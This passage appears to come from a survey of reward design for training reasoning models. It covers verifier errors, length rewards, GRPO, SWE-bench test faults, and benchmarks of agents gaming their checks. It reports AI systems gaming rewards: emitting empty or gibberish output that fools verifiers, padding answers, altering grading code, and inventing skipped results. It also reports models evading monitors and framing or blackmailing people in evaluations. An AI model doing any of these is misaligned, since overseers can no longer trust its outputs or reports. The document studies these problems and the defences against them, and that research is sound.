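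With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five sets of competition-level problems, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, step scores alone did about as well as an answer key. The best results came from combining the step scores with answer keys for a tenth of the 8,000 training problems:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
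|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Answer key for every problem | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step scores only | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Step scores and a tenth of the keys | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

These figures come from the best version of each model saved during training, so they don't show any decline from training too long. The five-point lead in the middle column comes mostly from one small test, AMC23, on which the combined method scored 82.5% and the answer-key method scored 60%. On the other four tests, they averaged 46% and 45%. Without AMC23, the combined method still led by more than three points for the other two models.

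The minimum also created a new incentive to write short solutions, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. In the example above, a single step that scored 0.95 would beat the complete solution, which scores 0.8. In one of two extreme forms of this that Cheng and colleagues observed, the policy wrote its whole solution as one step in some runs. The scoring program used blank lines to separate steps, and the policy had stopped writing them. The researchers traced this to the average that they subtracted from each reward, which penalized solutions with more steps. Calculating that average per token solved the problem.

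In other runs the policy wrote no solution and replied only "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. A process reward model of this kind scores each step from left to right without seeing later steps, so it gives a harmless opening the same score whether or not a solution follows. Every run that relied on step scores alone eventually produced such failures. In the run the paper charts, the step scores kept rising from training step 270 while the number of correct answers fell sharply. Using answer keys for a tenth of the problems kept training stable, because a reply like "Thank you." never matches the key.

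Even with some final answers checked against answer keys, training collapsed at step 365 when the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores. A few solutions had reached the right answer but repeated themselves at great length, and the verifier accepted them. Within five updates, the policy had learned to repeat itself on other problems too. The researchers tried giving no reward to solutions in which a program detected repeated text, but the policy began to repeat the same content in different words.

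### A reward that depends on length

From late 2024, developers trained reasoning models to write out long reasoning before answering, with room to notice errors and try other approaches. Yeo, Tong and colleagues examined how rewards affect the length of this reasoning in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025). They took models that had learned to imitate another model's long solutions and rewarded them only for correct answers. Even so, the solutions grew until many hit the length limit before reaching an answer, and accuracy fell, at times to almost zero.

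The researchers tried to control the length by making it part of the reward. They wanted short right answers to earn more than long ones. They also wanted a wrong answer to lose less if it was long, so that the model would think for longer when it was likely to fail. Let L be the length of the answer, M the maximum length, and

w = (1 + cos(πL/M))/2,

which falls smoothly from 1 for an empty answer to 0 at the maximum. A right answer earned 1 + w, a wrong one earned −10w, and an answer that hit the limit earned −10:

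| Length as a share of the limit | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | −10 |
| 25% | 1.85 | −8.5 |
| 50% | 1.5 | −5 |
| 75% | 1.15 | −1.5 |
| Just under 100% | 1 | 0 |
| At the limit | −10 | −10 |

This reward made length and training accuracy much more stable and improved scores on other tests. But with enough training, the model began to repeat itself on hard questions, which made its working longer without making it better at solving them. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, which suggests it was trying fewer new approaches.

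The formula explains why this happened on hard questions. If an answer has chance p of being right, its expected reward is

p(1 + w) − 10(1 − p)w = p + (11p − 10)w.

When p is below 10/11, or about 91%, the last term is negative, so a smaller w raises the expected reward. The policy can reduce w by writing more, even if the extra text has no effect on p. On a question that the policy has a 10% chance of answering correctly, lengthening the answer from half of the limit to three quarters raises the expected reward from −4.35 to −1.20. Real progress on the question would also raise the reward, but repeating a paragraph is easier. Yeo and colleagues likewise observed that the lower the accuracy in training, the more the reward pushed length upward and the stronger the counter-measure had to be.

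They countered this with a penalty for repetition. A program finds any sequence of 40 tokens that has already appeared in the answer and subtracts 0.05 from the reward for each repeated token. Copying a 400-token passage therefore lowers the reward by 20 points, more than the policy could gain by lengthening a wrong answer.

The researchers applied the penalty to the repeated tokens, not to the answer as a whole, and discounted it by 1% for each token of distance. A token 500 places before the repetition receives less than 1% of the penalty, so training mostly discourages the repetition and not the reasoning that led up to it. They did not discount the reward for a correct answer, because useful early steps would then have received too little credit. With the penalty, the model wrote shorter solutions and scored higher on the tests. The program detects only exact repetition, so it would have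 missed the policy that paraphrased itself in the PURE experiments.

Yeo and colleagues also tried the reverse for right answers, with a reward that rose from 0 for the shortest to 10 for the longest. Only right answers earned a reward, but length grew explosively, and the model became worse at finishing within the limit.

### How the training algorithm can lengthen wrong answers

Answers can also get longer because of how a training algorithm applies the reward, even if the reward ignores length. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward of all sampled answers to the same question from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of those answers' rewards. GRPO then averages the update over the answer's tokens, which in effect divides the advantage by the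 answer's length.

Suppose that two of eight answers are right. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The advantage is divided by the answer's length, so each token in a wrong answer of 200 tokens gets a penalty of about 0.0029, and each token in one of 2,000 gets a tenth of that. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that training therefore pushes the policy toward long answers when it is wrong. Among right answers, training favors short ones, because each token gets a larger share of the credit.

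Developers had taken growing length as a sign of better reasoning. The answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a prominent reasoning model, became steadily longer during training, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that part of this growth may have come from the division by length. The paper also found this division in several open-source versions of PPO, an older and widely used algorithm.

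Several studies report results that fit this explanation. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a small model trained with GRPO wrote longer answers when it was wrong than when it was right. This is weak evidence, because hard questions tend to produce both long answers and wrong ones. *R²PO* (2026) compared a model before and after 100 steps of GRPO training. Its wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while its right answers stayed at 212. This also fits the explanation, but the test used only 100 questions, so the difference could be chance.

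*RL in Name Only?* (2025) more directly tested the idea that penalties on wrong answers drive the growth in output length. It compared a method that trained on both right and wrong answers with a version that trained only on right ones. The method that included wrong answers produced longer outputs, which supports the idea.

The proposed remedy, Dr. GRPO, is a version of GRPO that does not divide by answer length, so every token in a wrong answer receives the full penalty, however long the answer is. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it also drops the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation. Another algorithm, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in all the sampled answers, so a token counts equally whether its answer is long or short.

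These changes remove only one cause of growing length. Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without first teaching it to imitate long solutions. Its answers became shorter and then longer, but never longer than before training. As they lengthened, the model moved back towards its original version, so the researchers suspect that the KL penalty was restoring its original behaviour. Accuracy rose throughout, yet words such as "recheck" and "alternatively" did not become clearly more frequent. Length is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has learned to reason better, whichever algorithm its developers use.

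### Training on format and length without an answer key

The evidence so far suggests that developers should check final answers and avoid rewarding length. A result in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. The team trained models to solve mathematical problems without checking any answers, and the results were close to those of models trained with an answer key.

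Their format reward gave 1 point if the solution ended with valid mathematics in a marked box, whether or not it was the right answer. A second reward depended on length. It rose from 0 for an empty solution to 1 at half the maximum length, then fell to −1 at the maximum. A solution with the wrong format could not earn a positive reward. The scores below are averages over three tests:

| Model | Before training | Answer key | Format only | Format and length |
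|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B variant | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 13.7% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 31.8% |

On three of the six models, rewarding format and length led to higher scores than rewarding answers that matched the answer key. On the other three, Xin and colleagues calculate that the final scores were 92% to 97% of those from training with the answer key. That comparison is generous because it includes what the models could do before training. Measured by improvement, rewarding format and length produced 78% of the answer key's gain on the largest Qwen model, 85% on Llama and 88% on Mathstral, which are still large shares for a method that needs no answers.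 The lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is less certain than it looks, since more than half of it comes from two extra right answers on a test of 30 questions.

The researchers also used three tests that they considered free of problems the models might have memorized. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 5.2% on these before training, 16.3% after training on an answer key and 18.8% after training on format and length. On one of the three, however, it scored higher after training on the answer key (15%) than after training on format and length (10%).

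Xin and colleagues attribute the results to abilities the models already had. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced at least one right answer in 64 attempts on 94% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test set. None of the rewards changed that figure much. Training mainly made the model better at answering correctly on its first attempt. More than 85% of the improvement came in the first 15 steps, while the model was learning the format.

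Given this explanation, the researchers expect little benefit for a model that can't already solve the problems. For example, a model that doesn't know a person's birthday won't learn it by writing the date in the right format. They also tested mainly mathematics.

The rewards also carried some information about correctness. A solution can't match the answer key if it lacks a valid final answer or if the length limit cuts it off before it reaches one. The format reward was therefore a crude verifier that caught some wrong answers and accepted all the rest. Unlike a reward for volume, the length reward gave the longest answers the lowest reward.

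### Random rewards

Shao and colleagues went further in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by using rewards that contained no information about the answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Almost three quarters of the gain therefore seemed to require no checking of answers.

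The gain depended on the model and the test. According to the review, random rewards barely improved Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse. Most of the gain also disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5-Math was released. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found that random rewards helped the Qwen base model but had no effect on Llama or harmed it.

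One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test during training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test without this contamination, only rewards for right answers gave stable gains.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* adds that the starting score was probably too low. The base model does much worse when its prompts follow the official chat format, so some of the apparent gain may have come from adapting to the prompt. A version already trained to follow instructions gained very little from this kind of training.

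*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination explanation because its training problems are not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This answers only part of the objection, since a model that had memorized the test problems could score higher whatever problems it trained on.

Researchers also debate how a random reward could change a model consistently. High and low rewards fall on every kind of answer equally often, so their effects should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. If the limit is a relative rise of 20%, a token with a probability of 90% can never reach it, since that would require a probability of 108%. A token with a probability of 1% reaches it at 1.2%. Clipping may therefore hold back unusual choices and strengthen the model's existing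 tendencies. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, and Shao and colleagues thought that random rewards had strengthened this tendency.

Others replied that clipping has too small an effect to guide learning and that models outside the Qwen family can also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

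*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the idea that random rewards bring out abilities a model already has. It trained an OLMo-2 model with rewards decided by coin tosses and replaced the math problems with random strings of tokens. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a math problem preceded the string. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Since neither the reward nor the string contained any math, the instruction must have prompted behavior the models had learned earlier.

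Whatever the mechanism, these experiments weaken the common argument that a higher test score after training shows the reward measured correctness, especially if the test is older than the model. To show that it did, developers would have to compare their reward with a random one, on several model families and on new problems. The same caution applies to the small gains from corrected step scores, which came from Qwen models on tests that included MATH.

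Unlike a reward for volume, a random reward has the same expected value for every answer, whatever its length, so the policy gains nothing by padding. Xin and colleagues did try rewarding length. They added the answer's length, as a share of the maximum, to the usual reward for a right answer. By step 54 the length limit was cutting off 52.9% of the answers, often before they reached a conclusion, and accuracy had fallen badly. The verifier still checked every final answer, but the policy could collect the reward for length without passing the check.

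## Rewarding only answers that pass a check: answer keys, tests and proof checkers (2024 to 2026)

A developer can stop a model from earning reward for length or empty steps by giving a reward of 1 to outputs that pass an automatic check and 0 to all others. Padding then earns nothing unless it helps an output pass. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), has improved models' results in mathematics and programming, where outputs are easy to check automatically. The three main kinds of check (answer keys, tests and proof checkers) establish quite different things, so what a reward means depends on which one is used.

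### What a pass establishes

To use an answer key, a program extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with a stored one. A pass shows only that the two match under the program's rules, not that the reasoning was sound or that the stored answer is right. A model can pass by guessing or by making two mistakes that cancel out. The program may also reject a right answer written in an unexpected form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of 90° for 0.5π and "180 minutes" for "3 hours".

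An answer that passes the check may also fall short of what the developers wanted. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *VERIFIER ERRORS IN RLVR*, mention an experiment by Helff and colleagues in which models had to infer a general rule from labeled examples. The verifier checked only whether a response labeled those examples correctly. Trained models often listed the labels one by one instead of giving a rule.

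Passing a test shows that a program gave the expected results on the inputs tested, provided that it did not interfere with the test. The program may still fail on other inputs. A program that fails on 5% of all inputs has a 60% chance of passing ten randomly chosen tests and an 8% chance of passing fifty. But those figures assume that the program's faults are unrelated to the choice of tests. A policy trained against tests can learn to write programs that work mainly on the kinds of input developers tend to try, and then more tests of the same kind reveal few additional faults.

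Lean is a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check it. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement, the policy writes a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from Lean's rules. If the proof passes, the statement follows from its definitions and axioms in every case it covers, however long or strange the proof is. Developers still have to trust the kernel and reject proofs that add their own axioms or use Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

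The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches the theorem the mathematician had in mind. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. If someone translates a claim about real numbers a and b but declares them as natural numbers, Lean will accept a proof that a − b is never negative. A contradictory assumption is worse. If a problem begins "let x be less than zero" and the translator declares x as a natural number, no such x exists, so Lean will accept a valid but worthless proof of any conclusion about x.

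An expert can check a translation once, before training, and the kernel can then check thousands of attempted proofs. But if the policy also writes the statements, this protection disappears, and rewarding each accepted theorem would again reward volume. The policy could prove that 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, and so on. Most mathematics exists only in ordinary prose, which the kernel can't check, so some developers train models to grade prose proofs instead.

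### The arithmetic of an imperfect check

Let p be the share of a policy's outputs that are right, a the verifier's acceptance rate for right outputs, and f its acceptance rate for wrong ones. The mean reward is

pa + (1 − p)f = f + p(a − f).

A perfect verifier accepts every right answer (a = 1) and no wrong ones (f = 0), so the mean reward equals p, the share of answers that are right. If a = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the mean reward rises from 0.34 to 0.58 when a policy improves from 30% right to 60% right. The mean reward rises with correctness whenever a is larger than f. If the two are equal, the verdicts carry no information about correctness, as with the coin-toss rewards in *Spurious Rewards*.

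If a checker's errors are random, every right output has the same chance a of passing and every wrong one has the same chance f. The policy can then raise its reward only by being right more often, so learning still goes in the right direction. It is slower, though, because the errors shrink the average gap in reward between right and wrong outputs from 1 to a − f. If the gap is 0.5, training needs roughly four times as many samples to detect it in the same amount of noise.

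Systematic errors are more dangerous. Take a verifier that accepts 90% of right outputs and rejects every wrong one, except that it always accepts wrong outputs with a certain flaw:

| Policy | Right | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, with the flaw | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.28 |
| Learned to solve more problems | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.55 |
| Learned the flaw | 5% | 0% | 95% | 0.995 |

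Training favors the last policy, which solves a sixth as many problems as the untrained one. Exploiting the flaw earns a higher reward than a right answer (1 against 0.9), and it also works on problems that the policy can't solve. Before training, the verifier accepted one wrong output in 70, so a developer who measured f then would have found 1.4% and thought it excellent. After training, f is 100%, although the verifier is the same.

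### Rules and models as verifiers in mathematics

Huang and colleagues measured both kinds of verifier error in mathematics and then used the verifiers to train models. They collected answers to questions from four training sets and had GPT-4o label whether each answer matched the answer key. Its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators.

When three widely used rule-based programs checked a strong reasoning model's answers, more than 99% of the answers they passed were right. But they passed only 86% of its right answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. They rejected more right answers from stronger models, partly because harder problems have answers that are harder to match. On general science questions, one program passed only 47% of right answers. Because these errors are not random, they may steer training towards problems with simple answers.

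To recover the rejected answers, Huang and colleagues added a small language model as a second verifier, which judged only the answers that the rules had rejected. They tried an off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters and a version of it that they had fine-tuned to verify answers. The fine-tuned version was better at the job. On rejected answers from the same strong reasoning model, its recall was 62%, compared with 49% for the original, and its precision was 73%, compared with 68%. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each verifier and took the best saved version from each run:

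| Verifier used in training | Average score on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 |
| Rules only | 55.0 |
| Rules and off-the-shelf model | 57.3 |
| Rules and fine-tuned model | 55.6 |

The more accurate verifier produced the worse policy. To see why, the researchers had GPT-4o score answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. For about 450 iterations, GPT-4o's scores stayed close to the training reward. Then the reward jumped, but these scores did not rise with it and later fell steeply, and training collapsed. The policy had learned to output a single symbol or long gibberish, which the fine-tuned verifier accepted as correct.

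The accuracy test had missed this weakness because its answers came from ordinary attempts to solve the problems. Huang and colleagues therefore tested the verifiers on 13 kinds of meaningless or misleading answer. Fine-tuning had raised the small verifier's acceptance rate for one kind from 22% to 35%. The off-the-shelf version accepted 24% of answers made up of empty symbols, yet the policy never exploited it. The researchers suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. If so, a verifier that isn't gamed in one training run might still be gamed by a stronger policy.

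Larger verifiers generally accepted fewer bad answers, but not reliably. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of them on average, while the mathematics version of the same size accepted 12.0%.

The verifier xVerify did much better with only 3 billion parameters, accepting about 1% or less of the bad answers in the main categories. It gives a verdict directly, whereas most of the other verifiers write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chance to affect the verdict. When they used xVerify in training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score throughout. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one policy with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger policy might find weaknesses that the 13 kinds of bad answer did not cover.

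### Errors that the training record can't reveal

GPT-4o's separate judgments of which answers were right exposed the gaming. Moya and colleagues prove that exposing it requires some outside information of this kind. They study a fixed verifier that accepts every right output and some wrong ones, and they treat training as a smooth movement towards higher reward, without sampling noise.

Let A be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, and h the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The share of right outputs is then A(1 − h). Training pushes A up but puts no direct limit on h. If A rises from 50% to 80% while h rises from 20% to 60%, the share of right outputs falls from 40% to 32%, although the reward has gone up. In general, correctness falls at any moment when

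A × (rate of increase of h) > (1 − h) × (rate of increase of A).

The left side is the correctness lost when errors make up more of the accepted outputs, and the right side is the correctness gained when outputs pass the check more often.

Moya and colleagues also work out when h will rise. Let G stand for right outputs, H for accepted errors and N for rejected outputs. For each group, let s be the average direction in which the model's internal settings would have to move to make that group more likely. Then h rises when

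(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + h‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The term with h in front is never negative, and it arises because accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted outputs. The other term measures a side effect of the changes that favor right outputs over rejected ones. It is positive if those changes favor accepted errors even more than right outputs, and negative if they favor right outputs over accepted errors. A negative side effect can hold the errors back while h is small, but the first term grows with h, so an increase in errors can lead to further increases.

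Simulations with a policy much simpler than a language model showed this dependence on the starting point. When 10% of accepted outputs were wrong at the start, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

A developer can't tell from the training record alone which accepted answers are wrong. Suppose two cases differ only in which accepted outputs are correct. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so training proceeds in the same way and leaves the same record of prompts, outputs, verdicts and model settings. A correction based only on that record can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers, because an output that is wrong in one case may be correct in the other. The KL penalty has the same limitation, since it depends only on the policy and not on whether its outputs are correct.

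Monitoring can still work. A person reading the accepted outputs would often spot the errors, but only by using knowledge of the subject that the verifier's verdicts don't contain.

Moya and colleagues get that knowledge from audits, which establish whether an accepted output is correct. Their correction adjusts the policy to make the errors found in audits less likely, after removing the part of the adjustment that would change how fast the acceptance rate grows. Since every accepted output is either correct or an error, any probability the correction takes from errors goes to correct outputs. The proof requires the audits to cover every accepted error the policy produces, which is hard to achieve outside a small experiment.

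They tested the method on a model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that was right in its last two digits and wrong before them, so a model could pass by copying it. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected answers, and then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds:

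| Training | Right answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 2.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |
| With audits of every accepted answer | 97.2% |

The policy trained with the verifier alone passed 99.4% of the time. The formula for the mean reward shows that f, the share of wrong answers the verifier accepted, rose from 43% (30 of every 70) in the initial mixture to 99.4% (97.2 of every 97.8) by the end. A penalty for rejected answers could hardly have helped, because the verifier was rejecting almost none of the wrong ones.

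The experiment was designed to make gaming easy. The model had already learned to copy the hint, and the hint was in every prompt. The audits were also always correct. A policy that discovers a rare flaw by itself could be harder to correct, since a small sample of its answers may not include any that exploit the flaw until many of them do. Still, auditing one accepted answer in four worked almost as well as auditing all of them, which helps when a proper check takes an expert's time.

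### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

Two audits by OpenAI in 2026 show how often tests are faulty even after experts have vetted them. Both concern SWE-bench, which developers use to compare how well models repair software. Each problem comes from a real bug report or request in a software project and the change that resolved it. The model sees the report or request and the code, but not the tests. Its repair passes if the tests that failed before now pass and the tests for other features still pass.

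In 2024 OpenAI paid engineers to review 1,699 of these problems, three to each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. One problem described a single bug, but its tests covered three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

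The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. That rate can't be applied to the rest, because OpenAI looked only at problems that o3 often failed. This selection favored finding tests that reject correct repairs. If a test was too weak to catch a bad repair, o3 would usually have passed it, and the problem would have been left out of the sample.

The audit also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original repair or details of the problem text for some tasks, so those tasks had been in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem didn't specify, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the project's release notes. If developers used tests like these as a training reward, they would reward models for remembering the original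 repair, while sensible repairs would be rejected.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. In July it published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation. By then, leading models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter picked out 286 of those tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all 731), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

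This time the faults included tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The agents may therefore be least reliable at finding false positives, the errors that a policy could learn to exploit.

The pass rate shows that models were passing broken tasks. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of the total, even if it solved every sound one. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum is 14.4%. A model could pass a broken task because the tests were weak, because it had memorized a solution, or because it happened to choose the right function name.

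### How often agents game the check

An agent that can run commands and edit files has more ways to pass a check than a model that only submits an answer. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as analyzing logs or speeding up a program. Each task had an honest solution and possible shortcuts, such as looking up answers left within the agent's reach, inventing the results of a skipped step, or altering the code that measured the agent's performance. A program searched the log of every run for such behavior, whether or not the result was right. A manual check of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs found three mistakes by the program, all false alarms.

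The table gives the share of gamed runs for five of the models. Solving the harder versions honestly took more work, but the same shortcuts were available.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models gamed the harder versions more often. The small increases for models with rates near zero could be chance, but an increase across all 13 is unlikely to be. Thaman concludes that gaming becomes attractive when honest work takes more effort than the shortcut. Gaming also rose sharply in sequences of five or more steps. The fifth step was the first whose result the agents couldn't check themselves before submitting it.

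DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training, but only R1-Zero went straight from initial training to reinforcement learning. The large difference between their rates suggests that such training encourages gaming, although their later training also differed in other ways. All of these models are now at least one generation old, so the rates are weak evidence about the latest agents.

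How often agents game a task depends at least as much on the task as on the model. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents to be gaming. The agents often submitted results they had recognized as invalid. Adding a prompt about validity lowered the gaming rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

Changing the environment worked much better. Thaman moved answers and grading code out of the agents' reach, checked intermediate steps and enforced strict output formats. Gaming fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. (The 13 headline rates average 4.6%, so the 6.5% presumably covers a wider mix of tasks.) The most effective single measure, protecting the grading process, cut gaming by 41.5%, and limiting access to files cut it by 36.9%. These figures cover shortcuts current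 agents take, and Thaman expects better models to find subtler ones.

Another option is to leave the loopholes open and use a monitor to detect gaming. In Thaman's runs, 72% of gaming episodes with visible reasoning included an explicit justification, usually that gaming was a sensible way to save time. A monitor that read only the reasoning would miss the other 28%.

The monitor's effect on gaming also depends on how the developer uses its warnings. If the monitor catches a share m of gamed outputs and each caught output earns 0, gaming still earns 1 − m on average. With m = 0.9, that is 0.1, which is more than an honest attempt earns on a problem that the policy solves less than a tenth of the time. If each caught output instead earns −1, gaming has a negative average reward as long as the monitor catches more than half of it. Discarding caught outputs from training is weaker than penalizing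 them, because training then never penalizes gaming, and the outputs that escape still earn full reward. But a penalty also applies to honest outputs that the monitor flags by mistake, and the policy can learn to evade the monitor just as it learned to fool the verifier.

### Whether learned gaming spreads to other behavior

A model that learns to game tests writes bad code, and it may also start to misbehave on unrelated tasks. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began to give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Later that year, a team at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning. Models that had learned to game coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals in other tests, according to a summary in *Shallow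 Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026).

The Anthropic experiment used the company's own models and training environments, so outsiders couldn't repeat it exactly. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried it with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. All four learned to game the tests under most settings, but the wider effects were inconsistent. In one version, the researchers told the models about the loopholes and asked them not to exploit any. Models in the most affected runs of that version misbehaved in 4.0% to 6.4% of cases on average, and the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, hardly changed.

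Most of the increase came from a few scenarios, including one in which the model could frame a colleague for misconduct. In another version of the experiment, the researchers first trained the models on invented documents about the loopholes. The smallest model then framed the colleague 65% of the time in one run and 39% in another with a different random seed. Some models already misbehaved more after this training, before any reinforcement learning, so the gaming can't account for all of the misconduct.

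Golechha and colleagues also noticed that models trained with a higher KL penalty more often reasoned honestly about a problem and then gamed the test anyway. This would be harder to catch by monitoring the models' reasoning.

Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to get around the tests. Once it had learned to do so almost every time, it scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in five runs on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, higher than models that hadn't learned to game the tests. The score averages the results of several kinds of evaluation, including a scenario where the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Because honest solutions failed the incorrect tests, the training pushed the model towards gaming much more strongly than a mostly sound test suite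 would.

The researchers compared two ways of preventing the spread. In the first, called inoculation prompting, they told the model during training that gaming was acceptable in this exercise. Models trained this way still gamed the tests, but they scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to game them. In the second, they trained the model before reinforcement learning on about 56,000 invented documents that presented gaming as helpful to developers. The model then spoke favorably of gaming, even when challenged, but after reinforcement learning its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no precaution. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between gaming and misconduct that they were meant to break.

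Inoculation prompting may not work everywhere, since Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from it in their models. It also lets the policy keep earning its reward with code that doesn't solve the problem. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes in the same environment, the model learned neither the gaming nor the wider misconduct.

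## Training models to find faults without inventing them (2024 to 2026)

Most of what people ask models to write has no answer key, and even a program with a test suite can have errors its tests don't cover. One alternative to answer keys and tests is to train a second model, a critic, to describe what is wrong with an output. People can use the criticism when they grade the output, or developers can turn it directly into a reward.

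Training the critic also requires a reward. If it earns a point for every fault it reports, it gains by reporting faults that aren't there. Rewarding only confirmed faults adds a check, but the critic still loses nothing by also reporting faults that are unlikely to be real. Someone also has to check each reported fault, and nobody has a list of the faults the critic missed.

### Bugs inserted on purpose

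To get code with a known list of faults, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code written by ChatGPT and describe each one (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The contractors could run an existing critic model on the altered code, and the researchers asked for bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts.

The new critic, CriticGPT, quoted passages of code and attached a comment to each. Contractors compared four critiques of the same program without knowing their source. They rated each critique on whether it caught the inserted bug, missed a severe problem, or contained a nitpick or a "fake problem", and on its overall quality. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rating, then trained the critic to earn high predicted ratings. An invented bug therefore lowered the critic's reward only if the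 contractors noticed it and marked the critique down.

The inserted bugs made it much easier to check what a critique had missed than what it had invented. Contractors had a description of the known bug to compare a critique with but no such reference for its other comments, so they agreed more often about whether it mentioned that bug than about its other qualities.

After training, a search generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

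reward model score + m × number of highlighted passages.

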